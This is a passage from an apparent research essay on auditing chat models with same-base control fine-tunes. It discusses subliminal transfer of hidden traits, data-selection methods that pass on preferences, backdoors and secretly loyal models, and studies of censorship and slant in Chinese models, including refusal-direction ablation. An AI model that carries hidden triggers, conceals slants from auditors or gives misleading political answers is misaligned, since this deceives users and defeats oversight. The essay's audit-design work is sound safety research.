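| Pythia models with the same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
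| Pythia models with different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student's general language ability suffered. But when students learned from the teacher's probabilities on text the students had generated, a shared starting model gave no consistent advantage. An auditor should therefore avoid controls trained, even indirectly, on probabilities from the developer's model.

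A same-base control trained on the developer's answers meets the main condition for subliminal learning. In the subliminal learning experiments, the teacher was usually a copy of the student with a system prompt or some extra training. But a commercial chat model has gone through much more training since the base, and none of the experiments tests how much of its behavior could pass to a new fine-tune of that base.

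#### A dispute about LoRA

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA adapters. In their experiments, it was strongest with medium-sized adapters and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They also found no subliminal learning with Llama 3.1.

Feng and colleagues dispute the first claim. They adjusted the learning rate for each size of add-on and found that the smallest ones transferred the preference best. The 87% result came from the smallest possible add-on. A student with all its weights trained on the same lists answered "cat" only 3% of the time, but the effect appeared with far more data. Tang and colleagues also observed it after training all the weights of a small Pythia model.

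The cheapest way for an auditor to train a control may therefore also be the most likely to copy a hidden trait. Training all the weights is safer but could still copy the trait, because open recipes use hundreds of thousands of examples.

The effect also depends on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues used Qwen's default system prompt to train a student on lists from a teacher model that favored wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt but in 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%. The auditor can therefore test controls with a system prompt that did not appear in their training data. If a suspicious behavior weakens in the controls but not in the developer's model, the controls may have picked it up subliminally.

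#### Filtered answers and selected pairs

Feng and colleagues also study "phantom transfer", which resembles the way open datasets are produced. A teacher model with a preference, for example for the United Kingdom, answers ordinary instructions. Researchers remove every answer that mentions the subject, and a language model told what the preference is removes any that hint at it. A student trained on the remaining answers still acquires the preference, and earlier work found that this can happen even when teacher and student come from different model families. Later researchers found that people and language models could often identify the preference by reading the filtered answers, so the transfer between families may depend on subtle hints that the filters missed.

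A model can even pass on a trait without writing anything. In "logit-linear selection", researchers start with an existing set of preferred and rejected answers. For a prompt $p$, a preferred answer $r^+$ and a rejected answer $r^-$, they compute

$$w = \left[\log \pi(r^+|p,s) - \log \pi(r^-|p,s)\right] - \left[\log \pi(r^+|p) - \log \pi(r^-|p)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the teacher's probability of an answer and $s$ is a system prompt that describes the trait. A high $w$ means the system prompt makes the teacher favor the preferred answer more strongly. The researchers keep the pairs with the highest $w$ and train a student on them with DPO, which can give the student the trait. An ordinary dataset builder who lets the developer's chat model choose the better answers may also transmit some of that model's preferences, even though the builder doesn't select pairs with this formula.

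### The effect on the residual

Leakage into the controls changes the earlier decomposition in a simple way. Suppose a fraction $q_i$ of the hidden addition $u$ has leaked into control $i$, and let $\bar q$ be the average over the controls. Then

$$\text{control}_i = b + o + r_i + q_i u$$

$$\text{chat} - \text{mean control} = (1-\bar q)\,u + (r_{\text{dev}} - \bar r)$$

If a hidden slant adds 20 percentage points, 15 points remain in the residual when a quarter of the slant has leaked into every control, and 10 remain when half has. If ordinary differences between recipes can reach 5 points, the slant becomes indistinguishable from them once three quarters of it has leaked. More generally, if recipe effects cancel and the auditor investigates only residuals larger than $t$, the auditor will investigate only if the hidden addition exceeds $t/(1-\bar q)$, where $\bar q$ is the average fraction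 that has leaked into the controls.

The experiments by Dubiński and colleagues give a rough idea of how large $q$ can be. In the letter-counting experiment, the student gained 16.8 points over the original model and its teacher gained 70.3, so $q$ was about 0.24. In the stronger variant, it was about 0.48. All of these students' training answers came from the teacher, so $q$ would probably be much smaller for a control that got only a few percent of its data from the developer's model.

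Leakage into only some of the controls also makes ordinary variation look larger. Suppose $u$ is 20 points, half of it has leaked into two of five controls, and the models are otherwise identical. The leaked slant in the five controls is then 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10 points, with a standard deviation of about 5.5. Subtracting the mean of 4 leaves a residual of 16 points, while subtracting the median leaves the full 20. The median works well here as long as fewer than half the controls are affected. The auditor should also check whether the controls with unusually high scores share a dataset.

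A single value of $q$ is a simplification, because a student can acquire a trait that differs from its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that this effect can be stronger than transfer of the original trait. For example, a control trained on answers from a model hostile to one politician might become hostile to another.

A behavior that comes from the base normally cancels, but if the controls' recipes weaken it and the developer's recipe doesn't, part of it remains in the residual. The residual can also be negative, for example if the developer noticed a slant in its base and trained it away while the controls kept it. A large negative residual is also worth investigating because it may indicate a problem in the base.

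### Tracing the data

For every dataset in a control, the auditor should record who or what wrote the prompts, wrote the answers, chose between answers and filtered the result. A dataset is best left out if the developer's chat model did any of these things, even if its answers look harmless.

This check can't find undeclared sources. People paste chat models' answers into web pages without saying so, and a seemingly independent teacher may have learned from the developer's model. The website hosting a document may also not reveal where the text came from. Only 12% of the CulturaX documents that Waight and colleagues matched to state-coordinated media came from a known government or news website, and a list of suspect websites would have missed most of the rest. Even if the auditor traces the post-training data carefully, the base model may already contain the behavior.

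### Controls trained on different data

The auditor can train at least one new control on answers written by people, and another on answers from models with unrelated bases. If the new controls lack a behavior that the other controls have, the other controls' training data is a likely source. The behavior should also be larger in the residual when the auditor uses only the new controls.

The auditor could estimate leakage directly by training two students from the same base model on the same prompts, one with answers from the developer's chat model and the other with answers from an unrelated model, similar to the letter-counting experiment. For a suspected behavior, the gap between the two students estimates $qu$ for a control trained entirely on the developer's answers, although part of the gap may come from ordinary imitation of the developer's style. The student trained on the developer's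 answers should not be used as a control. Nobody appears to have used this procedure to audit a commercial model.

Controls trained on different data still share the base model and can inherit its traits. If people write the data, they may share the developer's opinions, especially if they work for similar companies or live in the same country. Human-written data may also be too scarce to produce a capable chat model. Using answers from an unrelated model reduces the risk of subliminal learning but does not remove it, as the transfer between Pythia and OLMo shows.

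### A reference from another family

Only a model with a different base can reveal what all fine-tunes of one base have in common. But a finished chat model from another family, such as the OLMo reference described earlier, differs in both pretraining and post-training. The auditor can separate the two by applying one open recipe to the developer's base, $A$, and to another family's base, $B$. If the recipe has the same effect on both, then

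$$\text{control}_A - \text{control}_B = (b_A + o + r) - (b_B + o + r) = b_A - b_B$$

The difference shows what base $A$ contributes to a finished chat model. Comparing the two base models directly is less informative, because some behaviors, such as the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted, may become visible only after a model has learned the chat format. The recipe won't affect both bases in exactly the same way, so the auditor should use several other model families to see how much ordinary pretraining varies.

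Comparing models from two families can miss a behavior that both learned from the web, as well as triggers that no prompt contains. An outsider who publishes poisoned documents may reach every developer that collects them, and state-coordinated media reaches developers in many countries. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 political questions about China in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared the translated answers and judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favorable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. If an auditor used such a model as the reference for a Chinese developer's model, subtracting the reference's behavior could hide part of a slant that both models share.

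The auditor can use the same test for this kind of slant without a reference model by asking each question in two languages and comparing the translated answers. That would reveal a slant that is stronger in one language, but not one that is equally strong in both.

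## Released Chinese chat models and their third-party fine-tunes

Chinese chat models refuse many political questions and give slanted answers to others. They are a useful real-world test for controls because an auditor already knows that the behavior exists and roughly which topics trigger it. It is unclear whether the behavior comes from the base model or from the developer's post-training. Several groups have studied these models and other companies' fine-tunes of them, but none seems to have used a full set of controls.

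### What the official models do

Since August 2023, Chinese regulations have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) describes the more detailed safety requirements of February 2024. A service must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and at most 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. The requirements also cover training data, so they could affect the base model as well as post-training. Developers must reject any source with more than 5% illegal or harmful content, and they can't use material that China blocks, such as Wikipedia.

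In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, asking each question in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions about China, so a general tendency to refuse can't explain most of it. Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't prove regulation caused the difference. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four, was released before the 2023 rules took effect, but its academic origins might also explain its low refusal rate.

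They also counted answers that missed the key facts entirely. DeepSeek's rate was about 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. An auditor who counted only refusals would have recorded this as a normal answer.

### Weights and online services

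Some of this behavior may not come from the weights. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), DeepSeek's official app has filters on its servers that interrupt or overwrite answers on sensitive subjects. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with a panel of mostly Western models on 100 questions about topics that are sensitive in China. R1's answers differed from the panel's in all ten categories, but answers from a version hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. On 100 questions about American politics, neither version stood out. A filter might explain the difference between the two versions, but so might a different system prompt.

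An online service can also answer more openly than the model's weights do on their own. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested Kimi-K2-Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with and without internet access. Without it, the model repeated government positions on Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. On Moonshot's own website, where it could search the web, it gave balanced answers to some of the same questions. It began to answer others using international sources, then stopped and displayed a refusal.

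If an auditor compared the model on a developer's website with downloaded controls, the residual would include the effects of the website's filters and web searches as if they were effects of training. It is better to run all the models on the auditor's own hardware, without web access.

### Comparisons without a control

*Watch the Weights* compared the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with their base models. The researchers ran the same conversations through each chat model and selected the texts that aligned most extremely with the main directions of weight change. They grouped these texts by subject and checked the groups with keyword searches. "Midjourney", the name of an image generator, appeared in 83 of OLMo's texts, 47 of Qwen's and 27 of Llama's. "Marketing" appeared in about 80 texts each for OLMo and Llama but only 39 for Qwen. The researchers also reported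 many texts on Chinese ideology for Qwen, and inferred that Alibaba's instruction data contained such material.

The keyword counts give little support for this inference. The Chinese word for socialism appeared in 15 of Qwen's texts, 11 of OLMo's and 10 of Llama's, out of more than 4,000 for each model. But Qwen's selection contained more Chinese text than Llama's, and as a share of Chinese-language texts, the counts were about 1.7% for Qwen and 1.6% for Llama. The term for the Party's Central Committee appeared five times for Qwen and once for each of the others, too few to show much.

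A same-base control, such as Lambert and colleagues' fine-tune of the Qwen 2.5 7B base, would have helped locate the source of any real difference. If that fine-tune's main directions had also selected the ideological texts, Alibaba's post-training would be a less likely explanation. OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could check their findings for that model directly. They traced the Midjourney texts to ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, in which 371 examples mention Midjourney. They suspect Alibaba used similar data but could not check.

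Perplexity differencing, which ranks a model's texts by how much less probable they are under a reference model, produced clearer evidence. Its developers compared Qwen3-4B-Instruct with the Qwen3-4B base, using short random openings unrelated to China. The top-ranked texts often referred to Chinese law, regulation or politics. The sixth-ranked text told the user that something was illegal and contrary to Chinese regulations and values, and recommended science, technology and culture instead. The 51st called imperialism a sensitive topic and then praised China's commitment to peaceful development. The other Qwen models tested did not show the same pattern.

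An auditor could score the same texts with several open-recipe fine-tunes of the Qwen3-4B base as controls. If the controls assigned the texts probabilities as low as the base did, the language would probably come from Alibaba's own post-training. If the controls assigned them high probabilities, ordinary chat training might be enough to bring out this language in that base.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reports the feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party mentioned at the start. The paper compares Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Its crosscoder reserves part of its dictionary for each model, which makes concepts exclusive to one model easier to find.

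Qwen3-8B normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square. It wrote propaganda when the researchers amplified the feature and gave a more truthful answer when they suppressed it. Amplifying the feature on questions about other countries also made the model write about the Chinese Communist Party, so the feature doesn't represent propaganda in general. All five training runs of the crosscoder found this feature, while narrower ones, such as a feature for China's claim to Taiwan, appeared in only two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken already expected ideological features because of earlier research, and they note that most features exclusive to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior.

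The DeepSeek result is presented as a replication in a separate Chinese model. But DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B, as its name indicates, so the two models are not independent. The feature could come from shared pretraining, or from two companies following the same rules. An open-recipe fine-tune of the Qwen3-8B base could help distinguish these explanations. If that fine-tune had the feature but still answered the Tiananmen question, pretraining probably supplied the concept and later training linked it to refusals. The crosscoder might need more work first, because it had trouble in early trials that compared a base with its own fine-tune.

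### A fine-tune of the base

Leonard Lin's *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* (2024) came close to an informal version of the control method. Lin wanted to know whether Qwen2-7B-Instruct was a suitable starting point for his own fine-tunes. With help from ChatGPT and Claude, he collected about 95 questions that the model reliably refused, on subjects such as protests, the Uyghurs and ways around internet censorship. He also wrote a smaller set of similar questions not about China, which the model answered.

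Lin compared the official model with Dolphin, a series of chat models that the group Cognitive Computations had fine-tuned from the Qwen2 base. He concluded that the Dolphin models did not seem to have a significant problem of this kind, if any. This suggests that the refusals came from Alibaba's post-training rather than the base.

The test was informal, and Lin gives no refusal count for Dolphin. He describes Dolphin as "unaligned", so it might have answered almost anything. Its lack of political refusals is therefore weak evidence of how ordinary safety training would affect that base model. The questions about other countries partly make up for this by showing that the official model's refusals were not just general caution. Lin warns that pretraining might also have introduced problems, and advises users to test for them.

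### Fine-tunes for foreign markets

Ito and Takaguchi tested 17 Chinese models, four Japanese derivatives of Qwen, and four Llama models. They used 300 questions from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published to help developers meet the safety requirements. They asked every question in Chinese, limited answers to 100 tokens, and searched the answers for phrases such as "I cannot answer" and "As an AI language model".

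By this measure, the Chinese models refused or hedged 40.7% of the time, the Japanese derivatives 11.7% and the Llama models 5.8%. Rates varied widely among the Chinese models, from 0% for Baichuan 7B to 67% for Qwen 1.5 14B. They also varied among the four Japanese derivatives: two had a rate of 0%, one 11% and one 35.7%.

Some of these refusals would be normal for a model from any country. One question, for example, is how to use false information and inflammatory rhetoric to build support for Uyghur independence, and many safety-trained models would decline to help with disinformation. Llama 2 13B refused 21.3% of the questions. The Llama group's low average is a poor estimate of the ordinary refusal rate because its two first-generation models appear to have been base models, which rarely refuse anything.

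The two Japanese models that refused also gave slanted answers. One stated that Taiwan is an inseparable part of China, and the other called the Uyghur independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive". Ito and Takaguchi read the other two models' answers and found much less slant. They don't name the four models, but say that all of them had further pretraining on Japanese text, so one possible explanation for the difference is the starting checkpoint. Their list of 19 Japanese derivatives includes some that started from base models and some that started from chat models, but it doesn't show which four they tested.

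Colville and colleagues tested original Chinese models and derivatives from ten companies for a China Media Project report, with funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. They concluded that none of the models was completely free of official guidance. The Japanese company Abeja had built one of the derivatives on Qwen 2.5. When the researchers asked this model in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, its output included the allegations alongside the Chinese government's denials. One answer described the model as developed by Alibaba Cloud and inclined to support the Chinese government's position.

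The only Abeja model on Ito and Takaguchi's list started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained for chat. If Colville and colleagues tested the same model, its slant could easily be left over from that training. The model would then show that a light fine-tune can leave such a slant in place, but it could not serve as a control.

NurAI, a chatbot for Muslims in Malaysia and Indonesia, is also a poor control. The Malaysian company Zetrix built it on DeepSeek V3 with technical help from DeepSeek's team. NurAI gave a balanced answer to an English question about the history of Taiwan as "its own country", but when the researchers misspelled "its" as "it's", it answered that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. An auditor who used only the correct spelling would have classified the model as neutral on Taiwan, which is a reason to ask every question in several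 forms.

Colville and colleagues say developers struggled to remove the guidance, but the evidence is equally consistent with developers hardly trying. Abeja wanted a small model that worked well in Japanese for offices and factories, and it had little commercial reason to retrain answers about Xinjiang. Colville and colleagues also say that the cost of retraining discourages thorough work. Their study was qualitative and put each question to a model three times, so it can show that slanted answers occur but not how common they are.

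Third-party developers may also add political restrictions of their own. The same report describes Indian models built on DeepSeek that refused questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record. It also describes a model from a university in the United Arab Emirates, built on Qwen 2.5, that avoided discussing the country's alleged abuses in Yemeni prisons. None of these models would be a neutral reference on the subject it avoids, but an auditor could still use them as controls on other subjects if they had started from the right base model.

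### A student of DeepSeek's answers

The most optimistic result comes from a different kind of derivative. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports on a study by CTGT, an American company. CTGT had DeepSeek V4 Flash generate training data and used it to train a student model for financial work. It then gave both models 152 pairs of similar prompts, with one prompt in each pair about China and the other not mentioning it. AI models from four American developers judged the answers.

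The student did not inherit DeepSeek's censorship. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, DeepSeek V4 Flash claimed there was no evidence that they existed, while the student answered that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

This result is consistent with the findings on Abeja. A student trained on DeepSeek's answers doesn't necessarily contain any of DeepSeek's weights, and Albergotti doesn't say which model CTGT started from. If the student and teacher had different bases, the experiments on subliminal learning suggest there would be little hidden transfer. Training data for financial reasoning also gives a student few slanted political answers to imitate. The study covers one teacher and one student and doesn't establish why the censorship failed to transfer. CTGT also sells distilled models, although it says the ones it ships to customers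 don't use Chinese models.

For an auditor, the result mainly helps in judging whether the controls are contaminated. Open recipes contain a lot of mathematics and code written by DeepSeek models. CTGT's experiment suggests that such data may not transmit a political slant, but testing whether this holds for same-base controls would require an experiment with a student and teacher built on the same base.

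### Why the findings differ

| Derivative | Starting point | Further training | Languages tested | Refusals | Slanted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin (Leonard Lin) | Qwen2 base | Not described | Not stated | Few or none, no count | Few or none, no count |
| Four Japanese models (Ito and Takaguchi) | Qwen, base or chat not stated | Japanese text | Chinese | 0%, 0%, 11%, 35.7% | Clear in two |
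| Abeja (Colville and colleagues) | Qwen 2.5, probably the chat model | Not described | Japanese | Not counted | Yes |
| NurAI (Colville and colleagues) | DeepSeek V3 | Islamic scholarship | English, Malay, Indonesian, Chinese | Some | Yes |
| CTGT's student (Albergotti) | Not stated | DeepSeek's answers, for financial work | Not stated | Not inherited | Not inherited |

The table fits the idea that fine-tunes of a base lose the political behavior and fine-tunes of a chat model keep it. But the evidence is one informal test of Dolphin and a few questions to Abeja's model, and these models were built on different generations of Qwen. If Ito and Takaguchi named their four models, anyone could check whether the two clean ones started from a base.

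Fine-tuning on a relevant subject can also change a chat model's answers. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes versions of DeepSeek-R1 that researchers fine-tuned on factual answers to questions it had previously avoided. These versions refused fewer political questions and kept their reasoning ability. Fine-tuning on Japanese web text or financial calculations would presumably change the answers to political questions less.

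The findings on language conflict as well. Pan and Xu found that models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but Lin found over 80% fewer refusals in Chinese. Lin's choice of questions may explain part of the difference. He translated questions that the model had already refused in English, so the English refusal rate was close to 100% by design. Some of the refusals would probably have disappeared in any second version of the questions. The models also differed, since Pan and Xu did not test Qwen. Colville and colleagues found that Qwen3 aggressively defended the government's actions in Xinjiang when asked in English, but cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch in Thai and Hindi. A comparison in one language could therefore miss most of a model's slant.

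### Counting refusals and slant separately

In the experiment most useful to an auditor, Lin tried to remove the official Qwen2 model's refusals by suppressing the direction in its activations that controls refusal. The model then refused about 20% of his questions, down from nearly 100%. But its new English answers tended to repeat what it already said in Chinese, including the claim that the internment camps in Xinjiang were a complete lie.

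Refusals can therefore hide a slant. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 questions and gives slanted answers to 15 of the remaining 20. After someone removes most of the refusals, it answers 80 questions, 60 of them with a slant. The share of all questions that get a slanted answer has risen from 15% to 60%, but 75% of the model's answers were slanted both times. An auditor should report the refusal rate and, separately, the percentage of answers that are slanted. If a model answers very few questions, the second figure will be unreliable.

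Political refusals and slant may also have different sources. The refusals probably come mostly from post-training, since base models rarely refuse anything. Slant can come from either pretraining or post-training, and in Waight and colleagues' experiment, a slant from pretraining survived English post-training. If the same is true of Qwen or DeepSeek, an audit with same-base controls would leave the refusals in the residual but cancel part of the slant.

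Nobody appears to have tested this prediction, although a test would take fairly few resources. Researchers could fine-tune the Qwen3-8B base with several open recipes that include ordinary safety data, then ask these controls and Alibaba's chat model Pan and Xu's 145 questions in Chinese and English. They would also need matching questions about other countries to measure ordinary caution. Applying one of the recipes to a base from another country would help show what Qwen's pretraining contributes. INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air share a Chinese base and could be compared now, but there seems to be no published comparison of their political answers.

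### An easier problem than a hidden trigger

Even a successful experiment of this kind would be weak evidence that controls can expose a backdoor. Here the auditor knows which subjects to ask about, and Chinese institutions have published 2,100 test questions that cover many of them. The behavior often appears in response to plainly worded questions, and the regulations give developers a reason to want it. An auditor looking for a concealed trigger, like the one in Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models, has none of these advantages.

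A failure would be more informative. If the method could not show whether Qwen's political refusals came from Alibaba's post-training, even with several good controls, there would be little reason to trust it on a behavior the developer was trying to hide.
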